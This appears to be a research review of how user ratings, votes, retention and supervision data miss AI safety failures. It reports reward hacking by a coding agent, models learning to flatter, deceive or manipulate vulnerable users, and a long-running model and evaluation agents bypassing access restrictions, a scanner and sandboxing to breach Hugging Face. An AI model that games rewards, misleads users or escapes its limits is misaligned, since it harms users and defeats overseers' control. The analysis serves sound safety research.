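Composer also found two ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading a file. The agent learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures. Later, the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of replies with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward.

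Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live training but also more likely to be caught, since real users are trying to get work done and will object. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. In both of these cases, a higher reward did not mean a better model. The company noticed the missing edits by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and the post does not say that user complaints revealed either problem.

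Cursor also tests every new version before release to catch cases where training on user feedback has made it worse. The short cycle limits the kinds of tests Cursor can run. Testers took 27 hours on average to find a universal attack on Anthropic's original classifiers, which is far longer than one cycle.

### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Both companies report averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) looked for this kind of harm with simulated users. Its main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is small and old by current standards. The experiment is best read as a demonstration of what training on user feedback can do. It does not estimate how often current products cause such harm.

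In four settings, one AI model played the assistant, and another played the user and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant on those ratings, collected new ones and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
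| Booking a trip | The appearance of success, because the user could not see that the booking tool had failed | To lie about the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The assistant had safety training and at first behaved almost entirely well, except in some of its advice on harmful activities. Even so, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

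In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would thank a chatbot for an unwelcome truth, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Most had backgrounds that suggested independence, and they rewarded good advice. A minority had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to do something harmful. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result also held when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility.

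A little algebra shows why so few people are enough. If g is the share of vulnerable users, the average rating is:

R = (1 − g) × R(others) + g × R(vulnerable)

An assistant that treated all users the same would lose far more approval from the 98% who aren't vulnerable than it gained from the 2% who are. But an assistant that can tell the groups apart can raise R(vulnerable) without lowering R(others), so training does not penalize it. If vulnerable users' approval rises from 50% to 90%, overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, and a company running an A/B test would see a slightly more popular model.

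Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, whereas a user may have just described his loneliness or his politics in the conversation.

The researchers ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity before and after training, but these standard tests did not catch the problem. Even the models that had learned to exploit every user often scored about the same as before, and when only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the scores showed no difference from the original model's. The benchmark prompts did not contain the personal details that triggered the harmful behaviour.

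Checking the model's written reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers let a trained model reason before it answered, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor searching for malicious intent would usually have found expressions of concern for the user instead.

Another model could recognise the harmful replies in therapy and politics when it read conversations like those used in training, though it often missed the subtler manipulation in the other two settings. This suggests a better test than the benchmarks. If 2% of real users were vulnerable, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would include about 2,000 with them. The developer could replay these with a new model before release, but no one else has the conversations needed to do so.

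The researchers saw similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version, so it isn't limited to one model. The study's main weakness is that they decided what the vulnerable users would reward. Nobody has shown with real users how many would give a thumbs-up to advice that harms them, or whether a current model would learn to identify those users.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

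*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested real people, though they were paid evaluators, not customers. The researchers trained small models to win human approval on two tasks and checked whether people could still spot the mistakes. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

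The models learned from three signals. For reading, one reward model imitated people's judgments of similar answers, and another learned from users' votes on a public site that compares chatbots. For programming, the model received a reward if its program passed the two simplest available tests, because the students tended to write two or three simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
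|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, votes from a chatbot site | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The trained models invented more persuasive evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on programs written before training, so carelessness does not explain the students' errors.

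Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to reproduce the reading experiment and reported serious problems with its design in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model never received the passage that the question was about. The model in training received only the beginning, which was not enough to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could mainly learn to persuade. When they reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same option, A or B, almost every time.

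They then used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passage, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which seems to depend on details of the set-up.

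The critics retested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defended the design as realistic. They said that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power and that people with little time can't check a long document.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary, competent RLHF would cause the same thing, but the human evaluators still accepted more wrong answers after training. For user feedback, the original design may be more relevant than the critics' repaired version, because customers often lack the information they would need to check an answer. Chandna and colleagues distinguish annotators from users and accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*,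 an opinion post, blames thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for the sycophancy of GPT-4o.

Later experiments avoid one of the faults by giving the assistant the information it needs to tell the truth. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that could always see the full list of product features, while the simulated customers could not. When the assistants were trained on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction still rose while customers' real results got worse. One assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found the same pattern in a similar shopping test. The share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements) all became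 more frequent. The decisive weakness seems to be that raters cannot see whether the assistant's claims are accurate.

### How close each signal is to the outcome

Signals from users differ in how much the user knows when he gives them.

| Signal | What the user knows by then | What a model could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumbs-up | How the reply reads | Flattery, false confidence, cheerful goodbyes |
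| Accepted code suggestion | Whether the code looks right | Faults that are hard to see |
| Edit still in the code later | Whether the code has caused visible trouble so far | Hidden faults, or avoiding difficult edits |
| Rating after the result | Whether the purchase or plan worked | Harm to other people, or harm that comes later |

An edit that a programmer keeps is better evidence that the model helped than a thumbs-up is, because the programmer has to work with the code afterwards and will probably remove it if it breaks something. The reward hacks are consistent with this. Meta's model earned hearts by writing farewells that didn't help users, while Composer had to exploit gaps in how Cursor counted failures, and engineers could close those gaps.

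However, a kept edit indicates usefulness more than safety. Programmers may keep code with a security flaw they haven't noticed, and those who don't read the agent's work will keep both good and bad edits. Cursor's post includes no measure of security or of how often the agent exceeded its instructions.

### Asking after the outcome

The most direct remedy is to wait until users know how things turned out. In their shopping test, Liang and colleagues measured a customer's real result, or utility, as follows:

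- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $500 when a suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8. With immediate ratings, average utility fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. The researchers then showed the simulated raters what happened after the purchase before asking for a rating. Both utility and satisfaction rose, with utility rising throughout training and ending above zero. A study with real people also found better results and higher satisfaction.

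Developers can't let thousands of customers buy unsuitable televisions to train a chatbot, so the method uses an AI model to simulate the purchase and its result. The simulation can be imperfect, but it must not depend on what the assistant told the customer, or the assistant could earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

The evidence comes mostly from small models and simulated customers, in tasks where the right choice was easy to define. Simulating the result of advice about a marriage would be much harder. Delayed ratings from real users avoid that problem, but they lose some of the speed that helped make user feedback attractive. Cursor expects to face this trade-off as its agents take on longer tasks, with users giving feedback less often but judging a finished piece of work.

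*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers predict several user behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction. A developer could then notice, for example, that a new version gets more heart reactions today but fewer return visits next week, and penalise whatever behaviour reveals the hack.

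Where correct answers exist, training on them works even better. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of for winning approval, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. But this method doesn't use user feedback, and many chatbot requests have no known correct answer to check against.

### Safety training and filters

Developers can also leave the user signal as it is and add safety requirements. Meta added a separate safety score, but it still fell in both versions trained on hearts. Meta applied the safety score to a separate set of deliberately harmful prompts and the heart score to ordinary conversations, so the safety score did little to limit what the model learned to write to ordinary users. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when a reply already scores well on helpfulness. That would probably stop the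 stray goodbyes, but they have not tested it.

In the experiment with vulnerable users, mixing in general safety examples did not reduce the harmful behaviour by much, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on the public benchmarks, so a developer who checked this remedy with those benchmarks would have concluded that it had worked.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and politics tasks, the assistant learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter and then behaved in clearly harmful ways. In the booking task, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming to have booked a ticket. But training still rewarded undeserved approval, and the assistant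 learned to discourage the user from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. This earned the same ratings and was harder to detect.

### Tests kept out of training

A test can check user feedback only if it measures something the feedback leaves out. For example, the benchmark in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues has an average of about 34 tests per problem, and training rewarded passing only the two simplest. In one case, anyone who relied on the human evaluators would have chosen the worse program. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%.

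The public sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were also not used in training, yet they did not detect the manipulation, so leaving a test out of training is not enough. The test conversations must also resemble those in which users gave feedback, including conversations with vulnerable people. The developer should report results for vulnerable groups separately, because the average over all users can improve while results for 2% of them get much worse.

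Releasing new versions often also makes a safety test less reliable, because choosing versions by their test results gradually fits them to the test. A company that released a new version every five hours would use its release tests about 1,750 times a year. Replacing some test questions with recent conversations each week would slow this, as long as the company keeps those conversations out of the training data.

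## Observations of satisfaction, steering and adoption in deployed systems

Users' reactions can mislead a company even if it doesn't train on them. Many companies only track whether people like a product, can direct it and come back to it. Researchers have compared some of these signals with what happened in real use.

### Ratings of conversations that could mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a kind of harm that users may not notice. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. What someone truly values is rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is a conversation's potential to move the user in one of these directions.

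The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. A small model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those where the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 on a scale from none to severe. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

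| Form of distortion | What could happen | Severe potential | Signs that it did happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user comes to believe something false | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user adopts the model's moral verdicts | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over personal decisions or messages | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

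To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three forms of distortion and across subjects. A company that used these ratings as a safety signal would have judged such conversations to be better than average.

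Ratings were below average when a user had acted on the advice and the conversation contained signs of action distortion. Some people had sent Claude's wording to a partner or relative and regretted it at once. But people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings. Some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most kept their false beliefs. Asking for ratings after the outcome improved the shopping assistants in the training experiments, but it can work only if users recognise a bad outcome.

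### How far to trust the comparison

The rates in the table are rough. If Claude Opus 4.5 had wrongly rated 1% of the conversations that passed the first filter as severe, it would have produced about 1,100 false cases of reality distortion, nearly as many as the 1,140 or so it flagged. The researchers compared its ratings with human labels on 50 conversations, too few to rule out an error of that size. The ratings and labels matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. The first filter could also make the rates too low, because it removed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential. Users may also regret something without returning to tell the chatbot, so the researchers think the last column is probably too low.

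Random errors would tend to shrink the difference in ratings, but the definition of reality distortion may have enlarged it. The classifier was instructed to treat a user's arguing with the model as a sign of lower severity. People who argue with a chatbot are probably more likely to give it a thumbs-down. Flagged conversations could therefore have better ratings than average even if nobody preferred to be misled. The randomised trials of sycophantic advice are better evidence of such a preference.

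The low ratings after people acted have a similar weakness. The classifier recognised distorted actions partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Someone who sent a message Claude wrote and was happy with the result would probably not have been counted. The study therefore can't show how often people who follow a chatbot's advice come to regret it. Ratings were also below average where the classifier found distorted value judgements, but the researchers had no confirmed example of one to check the classifier against.

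Anthropic also warns that rated conversations probably over-represent both very good and very bad experiences. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but this bias makes the rise hard to interpret. Newer models may have behaved worse, or people may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The share could also have risen because better models drew fewer complaints about other problems. For example, if 1,000 ratings include 50 for flagged conversations and 400 complaints about broken code, halving the code complaints raises the flagged share from 5% to 6.25%, although the number of flagged conversations stays the same.

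Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and had the reward model choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. The answers it chose were about as likely to be disempowering as an average answer. Training with this reward model would probably not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

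### Public votes between chatbots

Anyone can take part in Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' preferences. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and games. If models A and B have scores a and b, the chance that a voter prefers A is approximately:

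P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

A lead of 38 points, for example, means that A wins about 55 votes in 100.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million of these contests. They found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard, and began the investigation because they thought the site was showing one of those models too rarely.

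Researchers measured the value of a second attempt by entering the same model on a leaderboard twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The difference is within the margin of error, so a company could gain those places by luck. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

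Companies also receive the prompts that people send to their models, and Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Singh and colleagues tested whether this data helps by training a model on different mixtures of it and other data. Increasing the share of conversations from the site from zero to 70% of the training data raised the model's win rate on a test with similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit for other tasks was limited. A developer can therefore climb the ranking by learning what the site's voters ask and like.

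LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the study contained several incorrect claims. They said any company may test several versions before release, and that the bias from picking the best one "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. They promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, they would mark its score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The Decoder reports that they also disputed the claim that submitting several entries automatically gives a company an advantage.

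Their reply is persuasive about luck, since new votes should narrow a lead that one of two identical models gained by chance. But new votes won't remove an advantage that a company gained by choosing or training a version to suit the voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators acknowledged that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. They added the downloadable version separately. LMArena's leaderboard policy (2025) restricts the ranking to generally available models, so people can at least use the model they see ranked.

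*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. This goes further than the evidence from Singh and colleagues, who studied unequal access to testing and data, not why people vote as they do. Still, even in a fair vote between two answers with the same dangerous error, the voter will probably pick the better-written one, which raises the score of the model that wrote it.

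### Testing whether people can direct an agent

Tests of steerability before release, such as Anthropic's sandbox scenarios and the warnings test that Hsu and Arnesen studied, measure how often an agent respects a limit that the testers set in advance. In real use, someone often has to notice that the agent is going wrong before telling it to stop or change course, and a test of the agent alone can't measure how well people do this.

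Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. The agent asked for approval before each action by default, and users could also interrupt it while it worked.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action go ahead automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

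Anthropic suggests that as users gain experience, they stop checking every step and let the agent work, stepping in when something needs attention. This is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may have simpler causes. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse permission, which doesn't count as an interruption, while a user who has turned off approval requests has to interrupt the agent. The most experienced group also leaves out everyone who tried the agent, distrusted it and gave up.

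Users usually interrupt an agent for reasons other than reporting danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In 7% of cases, the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Claude assigned these reasons, and privacy rules prevented staff from checking the conversations by hand.

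The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful if it asks at the right moments, but Anthropic concedes that some of the questions may be unnecessary, and Cursor's agent learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits.

### Trust and inattention look the same in the data

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. A manager might take this as proof that the agent had become safer. The number of interventions is roughly:

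interventions = corrections needed × share that the user notices and makes

Suppose the agent needed nine corrections per session in August and users made 60% of them, or 5.4 per session. If the agent improved and needed only 5.5, equally attentive users would make 3.3 and have good reason to trust it more. But users would also make about 3.3 if the agent still needed nine and they had stopped watching closely, making only 37% of the corrections.

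Over the same months, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, which supports the idea that the extra trust was justified. However, an agent can finish a task and still exceed its permissions along the way, so success alone doesn't show that users caught the actions they should have stopped.

Researchers can also plant a problem and see who notices. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

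This is strong evidence that people can become less attentive as they approve more requests. The exact figures may not apply to ordinary work, because the testers used an environment built for the study and had no project of their own to protect. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing most of its product's approval requests with an automated check.

In real use, people approved 97% of the requests to approve an action. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the actions deserved approval, since nearly all of them may have been harmless. But people rejected 39% of Claude's plans. A plan gives them something substantial to judge, and they may also reject it because they prefer a different design. Rejected plans are therefore better evidence that people are paying attention than that the agent is unsafe.

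A company could combine the two approaches by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request into real work, much as airports add images of weapons to X-ray scans to check that staff are watching. It could also record how often an agent stops when told to and how many more actions it takes before stopping. These figures would measure steerability more directly than the number of interruptions, which depends on how often people try to steer. They would also remain useful after a change of settings, such as Anthropic's switch to automated checks, which will reduce the number of human approvals however the agent behaves.

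### What keeps people using a product

The user base of Claude Code, a coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing website GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. This growth is good evidence that many programmers find the tools useful, but much weaker evidence that the tools are safe, because people adopt and keep products for many reasons besides safety.

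Someone might stay with a chatbot because it is cheap, because an employer pays for it, or because it remembers two years of conversations that would be tedious to repeat elsewhere. As a simplified model, a person keeps using a product if:

U − H − P + S > A

U is how useful the product is to that person, H is the harm they notice and suffer themselves, P is the price, S is the trouble of switching, and A is what the best alternative offers after its own costs. Safety affects the decision only through H, which leaves out harm to other people. A company could improve retention by cutting its price while the product became more dangerous.

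Heavy use can be a sign that a product has become worse. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine whose results deteriorate. People search more at first because they have trouble finding what they need, and then more of them abandon the service. A chatbot with worse answers might similarly receive more messages for a while, as users rephrase their questions.

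Return visits are less vulnerable to this problem than message counts, but they contain little information about any one answer. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022) found that systems that choose what to show people online are hard to optimise for return visits, because these visits are infrequent and only weakly connected to a single recommendation. The same is probably true of chatbots, since whether someone comes back next month depends on hundreds of replies and on events in that person's life.

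Companies can also give people time to think before asking what they want. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) recommends surveys, stated preferences and signals that take deliberate effort to give, so that platforms serve people's long-term aspirations instead of their immediate reactions. This would help with users who keep returning to a chatbot but wish they didn't. It would help less with the users who believed Claude's false confirmations, because they would probably have said in a survey that Claude had shown them the truth.

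### When a short test gives the opposite answer

Online companies have learned from A/B tests that an improvement in the first weeks can turn into a loss. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, explain that short-term effects don't always predict what happens once users change their behaviour in response to a product. Their work at Google concerned advertisements beside search results. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two such changes. Users become less inclined to interact with the advertisements ("ads blindness") or more inclined to do so ("ads sightedness").

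According to *Focus on the Long-term* (Linden, 2022), showing more advertisements raised revenue at first but lowered their average quality, so people gradually looked at and clicked on them less. Google found that it would earn more in the long run by showing fewer, and halved the advertising on mobile devices.

Showing more advertisements can increase clicks at first and reduce them later. If a company shows 20% more advertisements and people immediately click on each one 5% less often, the number of clicks rises by 14% (1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14). If people learn over several months to click on each one 20% less often than they did originally, the number of clicks ends up 4% lower than before the change (1.20 × 0.80 = 0.96). A two-week test would have led the company to make a change that cost it money.

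The effect of a change therefore has two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + learned effect

A company can isolate the learned effect by randomly assigning people to the old or new version for several months and then giving everyone the same version. Any difference that remains between the groups must come from how the earlier versions changed them. The company can also keep one group on the new version and, each day, show that version to a different random group who have not used it before. The difference between the two groups on a given day is the effect of longer exposure.

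An AI developer could use the first design to compare a more agreeable chatbot with a more candid one. After three months, the developer would give everyone the same model and check whether people from the agreeable group were more likely to hand over personal decisions to it. This would provide causal evidence, which the study of Claude conversations lacks. The search experiments measured clicks, but a safety test would need someone to judge the conversations or follow up with the users.

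Long experiments have practical problems too. If people harmed by the agreeable version stop using it, the remaining users will look content, so researchers have to follow up everyone they originally assigned. They also need a rule for stopping the experiment early if one version is harming people.

### Adoption and later incidents

None of these studies tests whether AI products that gain or keep more users go on to have fewer incidents. The nearest result is from Sharma and colleagues' sample of rated conversations, where high-risk subjects such as relationships tended to have a higher rate of disempowerment potential in months when they were more popular. If popularity were a sign of safety, one would expect a lower rate. But this result concerns subjects within one product, and the researchers could not tell what caused it.

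A proper test would have to compare incidents per task, not total incidents. If a product's use doubles and its incidents rise from 10 to 15, its incidents per task fall by a quarter. The test would also have to account for scrutiny, because journalists and researchers examine popular products more closely and so find more of their failures.

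## Case reports of which signal caught a failure first

Nobody has published such a comparison, but developers have described a few individual failures in detail, including which signal gave the first warning and how long people took to act on it. Four of the most detailed accounts are about OpenAI, and ordinary users encountered the problem in only one of those cases.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

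In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its most widely used model, and ChatGPT began to praise people excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

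OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced staff also talk at length with each new model. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

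Signals from users were also good, since the small number of people who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of this approval, despite its testers' unease, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the training used, so a good result mostly showed that the training had raised those ratings.

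*The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes many users sharing screenshots of fawning replies after the release, and Willison heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI's staff were also monitoring early use and internal signals, so outsiders can't tell exactly how much the complaints contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up.

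The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first fix therefore came about three days after the release began, and the full withdrawal was complete after about five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

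Complaints revealed the problem quickly here because the flattery was frequent and easy to see. People reading someone else's screenshot may also judge the praise more coolly than the person who received it. Ratings come from the person being praised, usually one reply at a time, which may be why the same product got good ratings and bad publicity within days.

OpenAI first promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second account, it added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Most of these changes strengthen checks before release, although OpenAI concluded that real use helps it spot subtle problems such as changes in tone.

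Many people were still attached to GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, and so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Later that month OpenAI said that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. People who are very attached to a chatbot probably have some of the longest conversations with it, so they may be the least protected. Neither tests of single prompts nor a few days of complaints about a new version would reveal this problem.

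### The long-running model

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to a new model designed to work by itself for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous geometry problem.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed the failures that followed. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then published them on GitHub, following a benchmark's general instructions instead. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and told the user that it was getting around a scanner that had blocked it.

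The GitHub incident happened while the model was attempting a benchmark, although OpenAI presents these incidents as lessons from internal use. A test of the model's ability therefore revealed a safety problem that it was not designed to measure.

OpenAI credits the discovery to limited access and monitoring. It has published no ratings or complaints from the staff who used the model, and it has not said how long the model had been in use before the first incident or how soon afterwards it paused access. thezvi complains that OpenAI's account does not explain why the earlier safeguards caught the problem only after it had happened. He adds that people learned of many escapes because the models reported having finished the task, so an escape for some other reason might have gone unnoticed.

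OpenAI closed the GitHub submission quickly, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method, and pausing the model could not undo that. Six later record-breaking entries cite the method.

During the pause, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and let users see more clearly what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. Staff then replayed a small set of past incidents with the new safeguards, which caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. Staff judged all the missed actions to be low severity.

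Some of the low-severity cases could have been worse. In one, commands were hanging, and the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine, but its command timed out before it could run. This would count as minor if severity were based on the damage done, even though a similar command might run next time.

OpenAI claimed that better scores on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in production, but it published neither the scores nor the rate of unwanted actions before and after, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a large gain on the tests halved the unwanted actions or hardly changed them.

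thezvi also objects that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts and do little to remove its tendency to make them. If he is right, the tests may predict how safely this model works under this monitor, but they would be a poor guide to a more capable successor that is better at avoiding the monitor.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators linked OpenAI agents to an intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

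The harm came from cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI was running on the agents. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The evaluations were meant to find out what the models could do, so OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company relied on isolated virtual computers without internet access to contain the agents, which could not officially communicate with agents on other tasks. The agents could reach an internal service for installing software, which OpenAI expected to be safe. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but the tests missed several unknown flaws in the service. The company also monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

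The difficulty of the tasks made the problem worse. The evaluation, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Some agents looked for answers in other companies' systems instead of giving up.

Many agents continued after they had the answer they needed. They had read about the public version of the test and believed that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version didn't check this. Hsu and Arnesen found that models behaved worse when they misjudged the purpose of a simulated test, and here a similar mistake prolonged a real attack.

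METR counted about 1,200 agents that communicated and about 700 that took part in the attack, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

No customers were using the research model, so there were no ratings, complaints or retention figures that could have revealed the problem. Several people and security tools detected signs of trouble, but OpenAI did not act on them in time.

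| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders of the later security response did not learn of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents' activity | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made the software service fail | Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed |
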